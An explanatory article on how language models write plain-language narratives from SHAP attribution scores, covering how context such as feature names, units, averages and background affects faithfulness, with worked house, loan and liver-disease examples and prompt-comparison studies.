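# Giving language models domain context when they explain machine-learning predictions

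## Attribution scores and their explanation in words

A prediction model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case from known facts about it, called *features*. For example, it might estimate the price of a house from its size and age, or the chance that a borrower will repay from income and past loans. A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to combine its features, and the learned combination is often too complicated for anyone to understand directly. One common remedy is to compute an *attribution* for each feature, which is a number for how much that feature raised or lowered a particular prediction.

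A table of attributions is still hard to understand for people who do not work with these models. Since about 2023, researchers have given such tables to large language models and asked for a few sentences of prose, called a *narrative*. Whoever writes the prompt also chooses what to include with the scores, such as readable feature names or documents about the field.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

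Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. Its values add up. For a model with *m* features,

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₘ

where *f*(*x*) is the prediction, *φ*₀ is the *baseline* and each remaining *φ* is the *SHAP value* of one feature. The baseline is the model's average prediction, the best guess about a case before any of its features are known. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* works through an apartment with a predicted price of €300,000, where the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area of 50 square metres +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. The four contributions sum to −€10,000, which is exactly the gap.

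The chapter explains such numbers by imagining that the features enter a room in random order. The change in the prediction when a feature enters is its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. The averaging matters because features interact. Suppose a model predicts $200,000 with neither of its two features available, $210,000 with only a large garden, $200,000 with only a location in town, and $230,000 with both. If the garden enters first, it contributes $10,000 and the location $20,000. If the location enters first, it contributes nothing and the garden $30,000. Averaged over the two orders, the garden gets $20,000 and the location $10,000, which add up to the full $30,000 increase.

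In general form, the value of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *f*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases. An example in the textbook chapter adds the cat ban to the park and the floor area. The missing floor number comes from a randomly drawn apartment, and the model predicts €310,000. Replacing the ban with that apartment's "cats allowed" raises the prediction to €320,000, so the ban's contribution in this sample is −€10,000. The software draws many such samples for every combination of features and averages them.

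### One house, as a table and in prose

The house-price example in Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), comes from a public dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa. It has three rows, with the SHAP values in dollars:

| Feature | This house | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-floor area (sq. ft.) | 854 | 583.0 | +12,757.83 |
| Construction date | 2003 | 1976.1 | +9,115.72 |
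| Basement area (sq. ft.) | 856 | 1,073.6 | −6,157.86 |

Together the three features raise the prediction by $15,715.69. They are only the three with the largest contributions, and the prompt includes neither the baseline nor the other SHAP values, so nobody could work back from these rows to the predicted price. A narrative of them might run as follows:

> The second floor raises this house's predicted price the most, by about $12,800. It measures 854 square feet, compared with an average of 583. The 2003 construction date adds about $9,100, since buyers tend to pay more for newer houses. The 856-square-foot basement is smaller than the average of about 1,070 and lowers the prediction by about $6,200.

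Most of this restates the table with rounded numbers. The comparisons with other houses use the column of averages, which is not part of a SHAP explanation. The remark about what buyers pay for newer houses does not come from the table. It is an *added reason*, a statement of why a feature matters that comes from general knowledge rather than from the attributions.

Wording alone can change what a reader takes away. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, keep the word "narrative" for a connected account and call a list in sentence form a "description", though other researchers use "narrative" for both. They set out one credit decision in each form. The requested loan, 3,632 euros, has a SHAP value of +0.13. The description announces a prediction of good credit risk and then repeats the +0.13, which a reader could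 easily take as a point in the applicant's favour. In the narrative it becomes clear that the amount counted towards *bad* risk and that the applicant's age and other features outweighed it. A plus sign means little until the reader knows which outcome it favours. (The caption over the same example labels it a high-risk prediction, so the direction is easy to lose even for specialists.)

### Rewording scores, or explaining without them

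In the house example, an algorithm computes the attributions and the language model only puts them into words. One could instead show a language model the inputs and the prediction and ask it to explain the prediction. Its answer would then draw on *prior knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training, not on measurements of the prediction model.

In *Explingo*, a system for writing and grading narratives, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) have the language model reword existing explanations because asking it to explain predictions directly risks inaccuracy and hallucination. Rewording can still introduce errors, but Zytek explains in an MIT News article that the language model has fewer opportunities to make them when it handles only the wording.

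In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of misclassified images with and without evidence of what had affected the classification. In one image, the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile. Blurring a cloud changed the classification, so the cloud evidently mattered. Without that fact, GPT-4 made a sensible guess, attributing the error to the lighthouse's long, thin shape against the sky. With it, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a launch. Across six such images, 66.8% of respondents found the guessed stories at least as convincing as their own explanations, compared with 75.4% for the stories that had the evidence. How convincing a story is therefore gives only weak evidence that it has anything to do with the classifier. Even the cloud story goes beyond its evidence,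 because the blurring test shows that the cloud mattered but doesn't show why.

Language models that explain their own answers have a similar problem. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a second language model to alter concepts in a question, estimated how much each change affected the answer, and compared this with the explanation. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations of medical answers were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly explanations may make them more plausible but less accurate about the model. A narrative written from an attribution table has the advantage that anyone with the table can check it line by line.

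### Three questions to ask of a narrative

That check settles only one of three questions: whether the attribution accurately reflects the prediction model, whether the narrative accurately reflects the attribution, and whether any reason added to the narrative is true of the world.

An attribution can be off before a language model receives it, and the language model can't correct it from the finished numbers. Exact Shapley values require every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice software estimates the values from samples. When features are correlated, replacing missing ones with values from other cases can also produce cases that are nearly impossible. Attributions also depend on the comparison group. In an example from *Shapley Values*, a model rates a penguin as unlikely to be female, and body weight emerges as the reason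 only when the penguin is compared with others of its own species.

The *faithfulness* of a narrative is its agreement with the attributions that the language model received. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, measure it by having a second language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and then comparing these with the table. *Sign agreement* is the share of features with the right direction, and *rank agreement* is the share in the right place in the order of importance. Zytek and colleagues use a similar test of accuracy in *Explingo*, but it does not penalize omissions. A house narrative that never mentioned the basement would count as accurate, and the omission would lower only a separate score for completeness.

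Generated explanations sometimes contain factual errors. In one story printed by Martens and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that a rejected loan applicant lives in "their own house", but the table beside it lists the applicant's housing as "rent".

"Faithfulness" also has an older and wider meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A narrative meets that standard only if the table accurately reflects the model and the narrative accurately reports the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues test the second condition and state that they assume the first. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. That is a good argument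 when the table is being evaluated, but it has much less force when a narrative is, because the judge can compare the text with the table.

Added reasons need a different kind of check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, who call them "assumptions" and asked for them in their prompt, give the example of a football team whose many fouls lower its chance of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". A reader can confirm from the table that fouls lowered the score, but the table has no information about what people in football appreciate. Many readers presumably like such reasons, but five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected to stories that made such assumptions, and one of them complained of "postulating beyond the facts". A reason can also be true of the world and still have no connection with the pattern that the model picked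 up.

The basement sentence from the house example shows how an explanation can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the narrative had read, "The basement takes about $6,200 off the prediction, because buyers see a basement as a drawback." This sentence is faithful, since the direction and amount match the table, but the reason is poor, because buyers will generally pay something for the extra space. A language model could easily make this mistake if it were given the negative score without the average basement size, because it could not tell that this basement was small. If the narrative had instead read, "The basement adds about $6,200, because buyers value the extra space," the reason would be fine but the sign would be wrong. Most readers would probably find this second version more natural, even though it misreports the model.

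An explanation's *plausibility* is how reasonable it sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as how convincing an explanation is, while Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, asks whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and treats its usefulness for a task separately. On either definition, plausibility can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

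An explanation can improve people's decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. All of its explanations would be false, but its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers.

### Attributions and causes

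An attribution describes what a model did with its inputs. It does not measure what causes house prices, and it generally does not show how the prediction would move if a feature changed. Linear models are the exception, since with independent features the SHAP value is a fixed weight times the feature's distance from its average. The Ames basement is 217.6 square feet below average and has a SHAP value of −$6,157.86. Dividing the two gives about $28 per square foot, but that figure means little unless the model is linear. *Shapley Values* warns that increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the prediction.

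The patterns a model learns can differ widely from real causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true causes. The model learned that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and the SHAP values showed this correctly. But in the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal slightly less likely. Customers who need the product use it more, so they meet and report more bugs, but they renew anyway. The simulated sales staff also offered the largest discounts to the least interested customers, so the model associated discounts with customers leaving, although their true effect on renewal was slightly positive.

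None of this matters for forecasting revenue, but it matters a great deal to a manager who reads that a customer will probably renew "because" of all those bug reports. It is easier to mistake an attribution for a cause in prose than in a table, since prose relies on words like "because" and "since". Cedro and Martens list cause and effect among the four properties that turn a description into a narrative. The statement that the second floor "adds about $12,800" is correct if it refers to the model's output, but an owner thinking of building upstairs should not expect a buyer to pay that much more.

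## What context can be supplied, and what each piece does

The smallest workable prompt pairs each feature name with its score. Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, gave pairs like these to Mistral 7B, a language model small enough to run on their own machine, and asked for a plain-language explanation. Their sample narrative attributes a *Titanic* passenger's high predicted chance of survival to her being a woman in first class, "which historically had a higher survival rate".

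The remark about history is an added reason. The rest is puzzling because the feature name "sex" and a positive score do not show whether the passenger was a man or a woman. Either the feature names included the values, as "sex_female" would, or the language model guessed her sex from its training data about the disaster. That guess would usually be right for the *Titanic*, but a similar guess would be much less reliable with a bank's own records.

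Other designs leave less for the language model to guess. In *Explingo*, Zytek and colleagues add each feature's value, a line explaining the order of the numbers, and one sentence on what is being predicted. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also include a short description and the training-data average of each of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Newer designs don't always supply more context. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, by Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), uses a fixed prompt with one optional line for "Additional Context" and no place for feature descriptions.

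Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built a whole Python package around context. In early trials they had given SHAP output directly to ChatGPT, and the summaries were often inaccurate or misleading. The package therefore has five optional parameters:

- `feature_aliases`: readable names for raw column names
- `feature_descriptions`: what each feature means, its unit and its coding
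- `additional_background`: the purpose of the model or the task
- `language`: the language of the explanation
- `reader`: either "general" or "expert"

The package puts the names, aliases and descriptions into the prompt as a table. It puts the SHAP values in a second table so that the language model does not have to read them off the chart, which is also in the prompt. The rest of the prompt is formatting instructions and fixed warnings about how to interpret the scores.

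| Design | Feature value | Average | Feature description | Background information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Zhu | no | no | no | no |
| Explingo, Zytek and colleagues | yes | no | no | one sentence |
| Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dwiyanti and colleagues | yes, in the chart | no | optional | optional |
| Nanduri and colleagues | no | no | no | optional |

### One patient, one layer at a time

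Dwiyanti and colleagues tried their package on laboratory results from blood donors and patients with hepatitis C. They trained a model to predict liver disease, a label that combined hepatitis, fibrosis and cirrhosis and applied to 9.6% of the 608 records. For one patient, the inputs and SHAP values were as follows:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 324 | +0.30 |
| GGT | 392.2 | +0.20 |
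| BIL | 67 | +0.10 |
| CHOL | 3.09 | +0.05 |
| ALT | 27.8 | −0.03 |
| CREA | 97.7 | −0.02 |
| CHE | 5.75 | +0.02 |
| ALB | 37 | +0.01 |
| ALP | 114 | −0.01 |

These nine values add to +0.62, and the prediction is 0.76. The remaining 0.14 must come from the baseline and the three features not in the list. A baseline of about 0.10 would make sense because roughly one record in ten has the disease.

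A language model given only this table would have to guess at much of its meaning. The next table builds up a prompt for the GGT row step by step and shows what a narrative could then include without guesswork. The wording is invented, and the limit of 60 is a placeholder for the laboratory's own limit.

| Added to the prompt | What the narrative can now state |
|---|---|
| Name and score: GGT, +0.20 | GGT raises the prediction by 0.20. |
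| Value: 392.2 | A GGT of 392.2 raises the prediction by 0.20. |
| Alias: gamma-glutamyl transferase | The name in full. |
| Description: liver and bile-duct enzyme, in units per litre | The patient has 392.2 units per litre of this liver enzyme. |
| Reference value: normally below 60 | That is more than six times the normal limit. |
| Background: the model predicts liver disease | The result raises the prediction of liver disease. |
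| Explanation of the scores: probabilities between 0 and 1 | It adds 20 percentage points to the predicted probability. |
| Reader: a patient | Your level of one liver enzyme was far above normal, which raised the estimate a good deal. |

Nothing in the completed prompt explains why this patient's GGT is high, so any cause the language model gives in its narrative has to come from its prior knowledge.

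### Names

Developers were renaming features for readers before language models wrote explanations. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure of the term. They proposed several properties instead. A feature is *readable* if it uses words or codes its users know, which rules out `x12` and `M_miss_DOB` (mother is missing date of birth). It is *human-worded* if it uses the most natural phrasing, and *understandable* if it refers to something people can reason about, such as age but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity. It is *meaningful* if users have reason to think it is related to the outcome.

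The distinctions came from experience with projects such as one in which social workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. People had chosen the model's features by hand and written them in plain language, yet most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", but the social workers preferred statements such as "the child has no siblings".

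A *feature alias*, a readable name that replaces a raw column name, therefore solves only the first of these problems. A language model can usually solve the second, since it is good at turning phrases like "is sibling is FALSE" into ordinary English. The last one is harder. A screener in the same project saw that missing dates of birth for both parents had lowered a risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". An alias would not have helped, because the name was already clear. A language model asked to explain that row would probably supply a reason, and the screener might then drop a sensible doubt.

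Without aliases, the language model must infer what the column names mean. ContextualSHAP's prompt instructs it to do so, and Dwiyanti and colleagues report that ChatGPT correctly interpreted `MedInc` as median income when given suitable background information, though they still recommend supplying descriptions. `MedInc` is an easy case because it comes from a California housing dataset that surely appears many times in language models' training data.

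*Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o correctly guesses the meaning of abbreviated column names. The model received the names in batches of ten, with a few worked examples, and synonyms counted as correct. It got 81.5% right on public data from American cities, but only 63% to 74% on four collections of company and scientific tables, where a table of ten features would therefore have about three wrong names. The paper's own method raised accuracy to 85.2% on the city data and to 88% to 93% on the other four collections. That method supplied the table's name and summaries of related tables, but the improvement cannot be credited to this context alone, because the method also added rules, step-by-step reasoning and a check for inconsistent expansions, such as `dt` as "date" in one place and "data" in another.

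Raw names can also look like ordinary words but mean something else. The German credit data, a standard collection of loan records, has columns called `moral` and `alter`. According to the corrected version, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository published as *South German Credit* (2019), `moral` is the applicant's credit history and `alter` is the applicant's age.

A wrong alias is probably worse than none. A patient who doesn't recognize "ALP" may look it up, but one who reads the name of a different enzyme has no reason to. Vague aliases can also mislead, though less obviously. If `MedInc` becomes "income", a narrative about a house price will probably refer to the owner's income, although the column gives the median income for the district.

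### Units and codes

A *feature description* is a short text giving a feature's meaning, unit and coding. Without the unit, the language model has to guess how large a quantity a number represents. A `MedInc` of 8.3 means $83,000, because the dataset counts income in tens of thousands of dollars. Bilirubin (BIL in the liver example) has two common units. A value of 67 is about three times the normal limit if measured in micromoles per litre, but more than fifty times the limit if measured in milligrams per decilitre.

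People get units wrong too. Zytek and colleagues wrote sample narratives by hand for *Explingo* to show their language model the style they wanted, and one describes a suspicious PDF with 262 KB of metadata and a total size of 74 KB. Metadata is part of the file, so it can hardly be larger than the whole. Most likely one column was in bytes and the other in kilobytes. A language model that learns from such an example cannot detect the mistake unless a description gives the units of both columns.

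Preparing data for a model can remove the original units altogether. Nanduri and colleagues, for example, standardize their numerical features, replacing each value *x* with

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

A standardized age of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above the mean, and converting it back to years requires both the mean and the standard deviation. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such transformations before showing features to users, and marking any value that software filled in for a missing one. Satellite engineers asked them for these marks. The marks matter even more in prose, because "the temperature was 41 degrees" sounds like a measurement even if software filled in the value.

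Codes cause the worst errors. Here is a constructed example. A lender's model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay, and its `tenure` column uses 0 for people who own their home and 1 for people who rent. An applicant who owns a home has the row `tenure`, 0, +0.08. Someone writes the feature description from memory and reverses the codes, so that 0 now means "rents". The language model produces this:

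> The applicant rents their home, which raises the predicted chance of repayment by 8 percentage points. This may be because tenants have no mortgage payments.

The narrative is false about the applicant and about the model, which favours owners. It would still score perfectly on sign agreement and rank agreement, because the direction, the amount and the value all match the prompt. The attribution is also correct, and the added reason is reasonable, since tenants do not have mortgages on their homes. A second language model checking the text against the same description would approve it. The applicant would spot the error at once, but may never see the text.

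The German credit data had this fault. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, explain that swapped labels made 96.3% of the borrowers foreign workers, when the true figure was 3.7%. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the wrong labels implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a regional bank in southern Germany were German. Anyone who counted the labels and thought about the result could have found the mistake. Yet the data had been widely used for decades, and researchers kept relying on the old documentation for years after the correction.

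Eleven of the 20 features needed correcting. In four of them, numbers that looked like quantities were labels for ranges, so a 4 under "present residence since" did not mean four years. Another feature used the same code for single men and for women who were not single, which makes it impossible to recover an applicant's sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, someone had also transformed the loan amounts in a way that nobody can now reconstruct, so a narrative that mentions "a loan of 3,000 marks" may give the wrong amount.

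These errors matter for narratives because a third of the narratives Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues examined explain credit decisions from this dataset. Housing was among the features with wrong labels. In the loan story by Martens and colleagues, GPT-4 described a tenant as having "their own house", but if the table used the old coding, its "rent" entry may also have been wrong.

A description can go out of date even if it contains no errors. The credit records date from 1973 to 1975, and one feature shows whether the applicant had a telephone line in their own name. At the time, this presumably indicated a settled household with some money. A language model given only "has telephone: yes" would interpret it by what a landline means today, which is rather different.

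### Averages and normal ranges

Calling a value high or low requires a *reference value*, such as an average or a normal range. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supply averages. In their football example, a team made 8 attempts at goal, which had a SHAP value of −0.051. Because the average was 12.3, the narrative could correctly describe 8 as relatively low.

*Explingo* leaves averages out, but several of its hand-written examples use comparisons such as "the relatively smaller above ground living space". A language model copying that style has to infer what counts as small. It could use the sign of the SHAP value, since a feature that lowers the price of a house is often below average. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that the sign is strongly correlated with whether a feature is above or below its average, so this inference will often be right. It fails when a lower value raises the price,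 as with distance to the city centre. Zytek and colleagues used a language model as a grader, and it gave low marks to narratives about PDF files with phrases like "the larger file size". They suspect that the missing averages caused this too, and suggest supplying more information whenever such comparisons are wanted.

The training average helps explain the score, because SHAP values measure a case against the software's comparison data, while a normal range helps a patient understand a blood test. The average may be close to the normal range in the liver data, where nine in ten people were healthy, but among hospital patients it could easily be an unhealthy level. Describing a patient's result as "about average" would then be accurate but falsely reassuring.

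Averages also go out of date. A 1,500-square-foot house might be large for one decade's sales and small for another's, and an average copied into a prompt stays the same when someone retrains the model on newer data. It is safer to have software fill in the averages from the current training data than to type them by hand. Normal ranges for lab tests depend on the laboratory and sometimes on the patient's sex, so any range should come from the laboratory that ran the test.

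### What the model is for

*Background information* is text about the task, the data or the domain that is not tied to one feature. It can clarify what feature names mean. For example, "AST" could mean a liver enzyme or basketball assists, and "ALT" could mean a liver enzyme or altitude. A sentence saying that the model predicts liver disease rules out assists and altitude.

Background also establishes what the scores measure. The *Explingo* prompt includes the sentence "The ML model predicts house prices", which Zytek and colleagues added partly to supply units for the contributions. This does not always work. In one narrative generated without examples, the language model wrote that the living area raised the price "by 16382.07 units". The prompt's sentence does not mention dollars, and adding that word would probably have prevented the error.

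If the background is vague, the language model fills in the details. "A medical model" leaves open whether the output is the chance of having a disease now, developing it later or dying from it, which need very different explanations. False background can distort every line of a narrative. In the liver data, "liver disease" covers hepatitis, fibrosis and cirrhosis. If the background described the target as cirrhosis, the narrative would present each positive score as evidence of a much more serious condition, even though every number was correct. The same error can occur when developers retrain a model to predict something slightly different and leave the old background in the prompt.

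### How to read the scores

The prompt also needs to state what each number represents. The *Explingo* prompt presents one feature as "(Second floor square feet, 983.00, 16216.99)" and explains separately that the order is name, value, contribution. A reader could guess the order in this example, but not if the value were 0.4 and the contribution 0.3.

Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT occasionally confused two symbols on SHAP charts: *E*[*f*(*X*)], the baseline, and *f*(*x*), the prediction for the current case. For the liver patient, *f*(*x*) is 0.76 and the baseline is probably near 0.10, so swapping them would make a high-risk patient appear low-risk. To prevent this, the package includes a fixed "guard prompt" that defines the symbols. The prompt also includes a reminder to the language model that a prediction is not a diagnosis, and advice for users to see a professional. The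 definitions supply a missing fact, while the reminder controls tone and would not prevent the confusion. Dwiyanti and colleagues do not report how often the confusion occurred before or after they added the definitions.

The prompt should also state which outcome a positive contribution favours. Nanduri and colleagues trained a model to detect faults in power lines, with 1 for a fault and 0 for normal operation. In one misclassified case, the baseline is 0.445 and the SHAP values add up to −0.45, which brings the prediction to about zero, or no fault. Yet in their discussion, they write that these contributions seem to point towards a fault. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues guard against such mistakes by supplying SHAP values for class 1 only, stating its predicted probability, and instructing the language model to describe every contribution relative to that class.

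The scale of the model's output also matters. Another model by Nanduri and colleagues predicts the logarithm of a building's energy use. If it is the natural logarithm, a SHAP value of +0.10 raises the predicted energy use by about 10.5%. A narrative that reported "0.10 more units of energy" would be badly wrong, even though the sign, rank and number were right.

### The reader and the language

Specifying the intended reader affects which facts a narrative includes and how it words them, but unlike most other context, it adds no facts about the case. ContextualSHAP offers two settings: "general", for explanations in intuitive, everyday language, and "expert", for critical assessments of the data, methods and results aimed at domain specialists. Nanduri and colleagues fix the reader in advance by asking for language suitable for "non-technical stakeholders".

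A single scale from general to expert mixes knowledge of the field with knowledge of machine learning. The audiences Zytek and colleagues list include *decision makers*, such as doctors or social workers, who know their field but usually not machine learning, and *impacted users*, such as patients or loan applicants, who often know neither. A surgeon does not need to be told that AST is a liver enzyme but may well need to be told what a baseline is, and a data scientist may need the opposite. ContextualSHAP's "expert" setting, which adds a critique of data and methods, seems to suit the data scientist better, although the setting's description mentions domain specialists. The two doctors who tried the package wanted short, focused texts. Describing the reader in a sentence, such as "a surgeon with no training in statistics", would avoid the problem, but ContextualSHAP's parameter accepts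 only the two labels.

A wrong setting usually makes a text tedious or hard to follow, but it can also lead to omissions. A language model simplifying for a general reader may well cut the small negative scores, which makes a prediction look more one-sided than it was.

The language parameter sets the language of the explanation. If an English prompt does not request another language, the explanation will normally be in English. Translation gives the language model another chance to choose the wrong term, so a clinic with approved wording in Japanese or Indonesian would do well to supply the aliases in that language.

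### Sorting the statements in the liver output

For the liver patient, Dwiyanti and colleagues filled in aliases, descriptions and background, set the language to English and the audience to a general reader, and used GPT-4o. Each request took about 15 seconds and cost less than two cents. Their paper does not include the descriptions, so readers cannot tell whether some statements in the output came from the supplied context or from the model's prior knowledge.

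| Statement in the output | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AST pushes the prediction towards liver disease, with a score of +0.30 | attribution |
| The patient's AST level is 324 | feature value |
| AST is aspartate aminotransferase, a liver enzyme | alias and description, or prior knowledge |
| This level is "much higher than normal" | prior knowledge, unless a description gave the normal range |
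| The high GGT is "possibly due to alcohol use" | almost certainly prior knowledge |
| The cholesterol value "needs further context to interpret fully" | a gap in the prompt |
| The prediction is 0.76 | model output |
| This is a "relatively high risk" | the language model's judgement |

The scores and values make up most of the text, and anyone can check them against the chart. The remark about alcohol is true in general, since heavy drinking raises GGT, but the data don't record drinking. They contain only laboratory results and basic facts such as age and sex, and the patients had hepatitis C, which is a viral infection. The word "possibly" keeps the sentence from being strictly false, but the remark could still mislead a doctor who takes it seriously, and a patient might reasonably wonder what information about their drinking was used. Background that named the virus would have pointed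 to a better explanation, though only an instruction to leave out causes would reliably prevent this kind of remark.

Elsewhere the wording shifts from describing the model to describing the patient. For example, albumin, with a score of +0.01, "marginally indicates liver disease". The score shows only that this albumin level, 37 grams per litre, raised the model's output by one percentage point, and that level is normal by most standards.

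For comparison, Dwiyanti and colleagues gave ChatGPT the charts with only the request "Explain this SHAP visualization." The package added aliases, descriptions, background, a table of scores and the guard prompt all at once. Readers rated its explanations higher, but we can't tell which additions raised the ratings.

The cholesterol sentence is the most useful one for a developer. A level of 3.09 is hard to interpret without a unit. If the unit is millimoles per litre, the level is about 120 milligrams per decilitre, which is rather low. A badly damaged liver often produces less cholesterol, so the positive score would then make sense. One line in the feature description giving the unit and normal range would have been enough for the language model to identify the value as low.

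## Prompt comparisons: how context and instructions change measured quality

The direct way to test how a feature description or an average affects a narrative is to generate narratives for the same cases with and without it, keep everything else fixed, and score both sets. Researchers have compared prompts since 2024, but they have seldom isolated a single change this way. They have varied the instructions, the style examples, the form of the numbers and whether attributions were included, often changing two or three at a time. None of the main experiments removed only the aliases or only the descriptions. The scoring matters as much as the prompts, because a low score can result from a bad narrative or from a scorer that lacks the facts to judge it.

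### Counting errors against the table

To score a narrative, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues take the entries that their second language model extracted from it and compute

agreement = correct entries / entries found

separately for rank, sign and value. A value that the narrative leaves out does not count against it, because the researchers wanted readable prose and not a string of figures.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative that shows how agreement is counted. It uses four features to explain a prediction about a school student, and it contains three mistakes. It gives the wrong value for how often the student goes out (5 instead of 4), reverses the direction of weekend drinking's effect, and swaps going out with past class failures in the order of importance. Sign agreement is therefore 3 out of 4, and so is value agreement if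 the text gives all four values. Rank agreement is 2 out of 4 because the swap puts two features in the wrong place.

Another problem is that He and Martens give the correct value as "4 times", but the dataset records going out as a rating from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). None of the three measures would detect this, so a narrative containing "4 times" would get full marks.

The extraction step works well on badly broken narratives. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 narratives from scrambled tables, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that team members had written by hand, but seven of those contained a mistake or an ambiguity, which leaves one false alarm among 53 sound narratives. The scrambled tables were an easy test, though, since each probably produced several errors and the check only had to find one. It is less clear how often the check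 misses a single wrong sign.

### What longer instructions changed

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used these measures to compare a long prompt with a short one. Four 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large) each explained 60 predictions about football awards, loans and school results. Both prompts contained all the data, but the long one added detailed rules, such as emphasizing each feature's rank and sign and briefly suggesting why the feature might matter. The ranges below run from the weakest to the strongest language model, except in the last column, where they come from repeatedly scoring the team's own narratives.

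| Measure | Short prompt | Long prompt | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 0.64–0.80 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Sign agreement | 0.77–0.92 | 0.96–0.99 | about 0.97 |
| Value agreement | 0.94–0.97 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.93–0.95 |

If every rank error were a swap of two features, the best result with the long prompt would mean a swap in about 15% of narratives, compared with about 41% for the best result with the short prompt. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The long prompt raised rank agreement by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the language model, while four GPT-4o runs with identical settings varied by only 0.08, from 0.90 to 0.98.

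The improvement was greatest in rank and sign, which the rules told the language models to emphasize, while value agreement hardly changed. Some of the gain may be in clarity, since the scoring counts a text as wrong if it doesn't make clear which feature mattered most. A short-prompt narrative that listed four reasons in no obvious order would lose marks even if it contained no false statements.

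These results suggest that the instructions accounted for most of the difference in quality. But the long prompt also had fuller explanations of SHAP, the task and the related context, according to He and Martens, who come from the same research group in Antwerp and adapted the prompt for their own system. The experiment shows that a careful prompt works better than a careless one, at least with language models of that generation. Because the background information and instructions changed together, it can't show how much a paragraph about SHAP helps by itself.

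He and Martens also tested giving the language model feedback on its draft. In their simplest design, the model gets its narrative back with a list of the features that have errors in rank, sign or value, and revises it. Three rounds of this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. The revisions stop once the check finds no more errors, so a mistake that it cannot detect, like "4 times", would remain after every round.

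### Five prompts and one average

In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues changed the instructions in smaller steps. Their plain prompt asked for a simple narrative. Four variants asked, respectively, for conversational wording for people new to machine learning, comparisons with the average, no numbers, and every number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced, each responded three times to each of the five prompts for each of six cases, producing 90 narratives per model.

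All five prompts supplied the average of every feature, so the comparison variant added no data. It tested whether a language model uses the averages more when told to. The conversational variant changed the tone and also dropped the sentence stating that the model predicts house prices.

The paper reports only averages over all five prompts, so its results don't show how the prompts compare, although the study's design was well suited to testing this. The averages do allow a comparison of the two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.79 for soundness (the absence of errors and misleading statements) and GPT-3.5 scored 1.21. For context-awareness, the scores were 0.89 and 0.52. GPT-4's responses were also about twice as long, which left more room for context. The researchers scored the responses themselves.

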